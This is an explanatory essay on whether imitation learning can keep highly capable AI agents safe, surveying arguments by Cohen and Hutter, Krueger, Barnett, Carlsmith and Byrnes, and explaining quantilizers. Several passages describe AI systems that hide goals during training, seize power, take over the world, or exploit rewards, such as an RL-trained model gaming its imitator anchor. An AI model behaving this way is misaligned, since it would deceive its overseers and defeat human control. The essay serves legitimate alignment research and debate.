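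## Is imitating people a safe basis for very capable agents?

The mistakes described so far usually harm a few people at a time. Some researchers worry that a much more capable agent could take control of the world from people, and imitation appeals to them because people don't do that. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen (2019) suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them pictures, videos and other files, and training a policy to reproduce what they type in response. Engineers would then freeze the policy and run many copies of it, each much faster than a person. Cohen thought this would be pretty safe, and asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

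### The argument from history

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the case in more detail in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from a person, so by this argument an advanced imitator should be safer than a crude one.

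Cohen and Hutter don't extend the argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead. Developers train those agents to be as competent as possible, whether or not the result resembles a person, and a sufficiently competent one could plausibly cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict such agents and treat imitators more leniently.

The argument also assumes that the agent imitates people well. In Christiano's example, a robot that can't stack blocks as fast as a person imitates the person best by always knocking them over. This problem should be smaller for an agent that types, because a computer can type anything a person can. But the agent can still misjudge what a person would type in a situation that nobody recorded, and several of the objections concern such situations.

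### Planning without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a network that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too. It is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. A person might look only a few years ahead, or stop once a result is good enough, while the network might learn to plan without these limits. It would then have reason to gather resources and avoid interference, because both help with almost any goal.

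In the discussion of Cohen's post, Krueger added that planning without limits is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, so a network biased towards simple explanations might learn it instead. Cohen answered that the recordings would quickly rule it out, because someone who planned that well would act very differently from the people in the house. Suppose the network initially assigns an unlimited planner 1,000 times the probability of a human one, but each recorded decision is half as probable under the unlimited planner as under the human one. After 10 decisions the two are about equally likely, and after 20 the human planner is about 1,000 times as likely.

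Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks may not compare all the explanations at once. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human restrictions, and it could be dangerous in between.

Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that some of the recorded human actions may happen to be optimal, so the imitator learns to act optimally in similar situations. They reply that a model that copied people in most situations and behaved optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result.

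These replies work only if the recordings include decisions that the two kinds of planner would make differently. Someone who would seize power if it were safe, but has never had the chance, may go to work and answer emails like everyone else. If every recorded decision is equally likely under both planners, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unlimited one, however many decisions are recorded.

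### Hidden goals and fictional villains

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose part of the network has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it predicts badly. To protect that goal, it could imitate people perfectly during training, so that tests at that stage would find nothing wrong, and then pursue the goal once people rely on the system.

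Cohen and Hutter doubt that a scheming part of the network would have the beliefs it needs to scheme. It may know a lot about the world, because that helps it predict people, but it can predict them without considering how its own computations affect the world afterward. Nothing in training would have shown it any such effects. They also expect training to gradually remove the scheming part. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the scheming part only approves the answer. Since this adds nothing to the prediction, training should find a better use for its parameters. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

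Another objection comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. An imitator of human text might treat its own situation as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over. If the persona selection model is right, language models do play characters, which makes this scenario more plausible. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of an author would at best describe the plan in outline. That holds for a network whose abilities all come from imitating authors, but it is less reassuring if developers add other abilities through reinforcement learning.

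### What if people only lacked the means?

When Grilo (2024) posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected to its argument from history. Barnett wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so there is no data on what people would do if they could. Grilo replied, without evidence, that people's appetite for wealth diminishes as they get richer, and that someone given $10 million wouldn't take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Barnett, also without evidence, said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and keep it.

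Barnett still thinks imitators are probably safe, but his reason is that imitation is unlikely to give them godlike powers. This kind of safety is less durable because it disappears if they gain such powers another way.

The claim about extinction is better supported, since Barnett too is fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want it. Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion that some extremists do call for mass death, so it matters whom the agent imitates. Grilo expects that such groups won't be able to afford the most powerful models. But a ruler can do enormous harm without killing everyone, and history offers less reassurance about harm of that kind.

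Cohen's plan would also multiply the effects of the human dispositions that the agents copy. A million copies, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 million years' worth of human thinking in one year. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting something disastrous, the copies would make about 100 attempts a year. Eight billion people would make far more attempts, but other people usually stop them. Copies of one policy may be worse at stopping one another because they are likely to make the same decision in the same situation.

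Commenters on Cohen's post also worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in extreme circumstances. Being run as one of a million fast copies would surely be an extreme circumstance. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, speed is an advantage because a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as technology improves and become, in effect, a superhuman alignment researcher. The post leaves open how to let the simulation improve itself safely.

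### Choosing from the best of what people might do

An imitator usually won't do much better than the people it copies, while an agent that maximises a score may find a harmful way to raise it that nobody foresaw. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts with a distribution γ, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, then draws one at random from the top fraction q, according to the human probabilities.

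Suppose the goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses from the most profitable 1% of the plans a person might follow, most of which are probably harmless.

Within the top fraction, each action becomes 1/q times as likely as it was for a person, and all other actions get a probability of zero. If action a causes harm c(a), which can't be negative, then

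expected harm = Σ_top [γ(a)/q] · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_all γ(a) · c(a).

The inequality holds because including the remaining actions can only add harm. The sum on the right is the expected harm from a person, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If people cause a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000. It reaches this limit if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, which could happen if crashing the market is very profitable. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are disastrous.

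MIRI also reports that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. To keep the guarantee for every possible kind of harm, an agent must be no more than 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action, because that action might be the only harmful one. The agent does best within this limit by making the highest-ranked actions as likely as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

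The bound also applies to human flaws. The table gives the highest rate at which a quantilizer could show each behaviour, based on made-up human rates.

| Behaviour | How often people do it | Limit with q = 0.1 | Limit with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Driving through a red light | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Stopping fully at an empty stop sign | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
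| Pulling out too early at a junction | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee never limits harm to less than the human level, and it gets weaker as the agent optimises harder. It doesn't limit behaviour that people show more often than q, which includes most shared biases and customary rule-breaking. Whether a quantilizer repeats these depends on its goal. One that aims to save time will roll through every empty stop sign, while one whose goal rewards full stops will stop half the time with q = 0.01, because full stops make up half of the top 1% of human actions ranked by that goal.

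The bound covers one choice at a time. A quantilizer that made 10,000 choices a day at the disaster rate in the last column could cause one disaster a day on average, while a person making as many choices would cause one every 100 days. The risk can be greater when choices build on one another. An agent that chooses from the top tenth at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as a person would, so a human disaster rate of one in a million gives no protection. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and MIRI stresses that the choice of γ matters a lot.

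*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that a quantilizer tends to seek power when its base distribution γ is uniform, meaning that every option is equally likely. Choosing at random from the top options therefore isn't enough to make an agent safe. The protection has to come from a base distribution in which power-seeking is rare, as it may be among people.

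### The imitator's guesses about new situations

Nobody can write down what people would do in every situation, so in practice γ has to come from a network that imitates them. The bound then multiplies the network's disaster rate by 1/q, instead of the human rate. If people cause a disaster one time in a million, but the network would cause one in 1,000 times in an unfamiliar situation, the bound with q = 0.01 is 10%.

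*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning with a human anchor, as some of the driving policies were. Developers train chatbots in a similar way. The paper's theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might explain people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

For any program that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns nearly the most reward. If this second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator starts by giving it 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Recordings can't change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions about everything before the event. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a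 probability of at least about 2^−Δ, however well the recorded people behaved. For Δ = 20, that is about one in a million.

An agent that only imitates would rarely produce behaviour with such a small probability. But reinforcement learning can find that behaviour and make it certain, while adding at most about Δ bits of KL divergence over the agent's whole lifetime. So Cohen, who also wrote the argument from history, can consistently hold that imitation is probably safe by itself but is an unreliable way to restrain an agent trained for reward.

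More recordings hardly help. As more of the simplest events are recorded, the next unprecedented one takes a slightly longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows extremely slowly. They cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The resulting agent exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. This supports part of the theory, but it doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is simple enough in practice for the theorem's worst case to apply.

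Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical version. It proves a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and shows that requests for help quickly become rarer. Like DAgger, this method requires a person who can answer. The ideal version also needs an impossible amount of computation, so the researchers couldn't test it.

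### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

In the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an agent can be safe even if its motives are somewhat alien. The essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe motives built from human concepts, whether or not people have those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

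Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimised the whole future as hard as it could, a small error in its values might ruin everything. But developers can aim for an agent that follows instructions and rejects any option to seize power, which leaves more room for error. Rejecting dangerous options is more like labelling photos of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible. A network with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still label most photos correctly, though it might do badly at producing that image.

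Suppose one agent cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second agent can be as safe as the first if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. People also have slightly different concepts of honesty, yet they often trust one another in new situations.

People find it harder to predict how alien motives will apply in a new case. If developers knew that a network recognised cats exactly as people do, they could anticipate its answers to unfamiliar photos, including its mistakes. With an alien motive such as schmonesty, they have to rely more on testing. Human-likeness is one source of confidence about what an agent will do, but Carlsmith thinks there can be others. Existing AI systems already follow instructions fairly well in situations somewhat unlike their training.

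Human-like motives wouldn't guarantee safety. An agent that refuses to lie might look for a way to gain power without lying, and if it had enough options it would probably find one. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit an agent's options as well as shape its motives, and to test it at each level of ability before giving it riskier work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it could do so much more. Carlsmith thinks careful steps might avoid this, but is much more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. He calls relying on alien motives in general "extremely scary".

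### Will an imitator stay an imitator?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default, since most of the people they imitate aren't. But Byrnes worries that developers won't stop at imitation.

Byrnes sees only two practical ways for an AI to find the actions needed to run a company for years or found a new science. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about the results it wants. Such a search tends to find actions that exploit gaps in the objective. Under a rule against lying, for example, the AI learns only to avoid getting caught. In a smaller-scale case, the self-play car avoided a penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane.

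Byrnes then argues that, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it, the most capable systems would be ruthless whether or not language models get far beyond what people already know. If the models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they won't get that far, and developers will turn to another method that can. If they do get that far, it will be because someone made them search for results.

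People can go far beyond the examples available to them. With much the same brains as their ancestors in prehistoric Africa, they invented writing, science and industry without anyone to copy. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and hoping for similar progress. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. Byrnes thinks only testing ideas by their results could work for that long, and that centuries of such learning would dilute what the models had taken from human text.

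A reader objected that people made this progress without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts, so a good enough imitator might do the same. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to invent a subject of its own. This reply is about language models, so the objection would still stand if another kind of imitator could learn how people learn, along with the instincts that restrain them.

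Developers could also repeat the agent's character training as it continues to learn. That training works partly because people who promise in writing to be honest usually are honest afterwards, but a network that has moved far from human text may no longer connect the promise with the behaviour. Nobody knows how much repetition would be enough to preserve the agent's character.

Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, but the same reader pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. If reinforcement learning now contributes more than Byrnes thinks, language models may already be moving away from imitation. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing a model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning, especially when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

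### What the sides disagree about

Cohen and Hutter expect a good imitator to remain recognisably human in situations that nobody recorded. Krueger and Barnett are less sure, because ordinary recordings contain little evidence of how someone would use far greater abilities or power. Carlsmith suggests training AIs on one range of choices and testing them on another to see how well good behaviour carries over. But no experiment can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so the most important case would still require some guesswork.

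Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitators are relatively safe and powerful planners are dangerous. They disagree about whether developers will be content with imitators, so even a perfect imitator wouldn't settle the dispute. Cohen and Hutter hope that regulation can hold back the planners, while Byrnes expects someone to build them because AIs that could invent whole new industries would be enormously valuable.

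Imitators may also take longer to develop than agents with goals. A commenter on Cohen's post argued that an imitator has to spend effort modelling people's biases and other quirks, while an agent with a goal can ignore any that don't affect that goal, so the dangerous agent might arrive first. Cohen replied that an agent trying to take over the world would also need a good model of people, including how they reason about threats. But the plan would require every serious AI laboratory to keep to imitation, and Cohen called persuading them "neither trivial nor hopeless".
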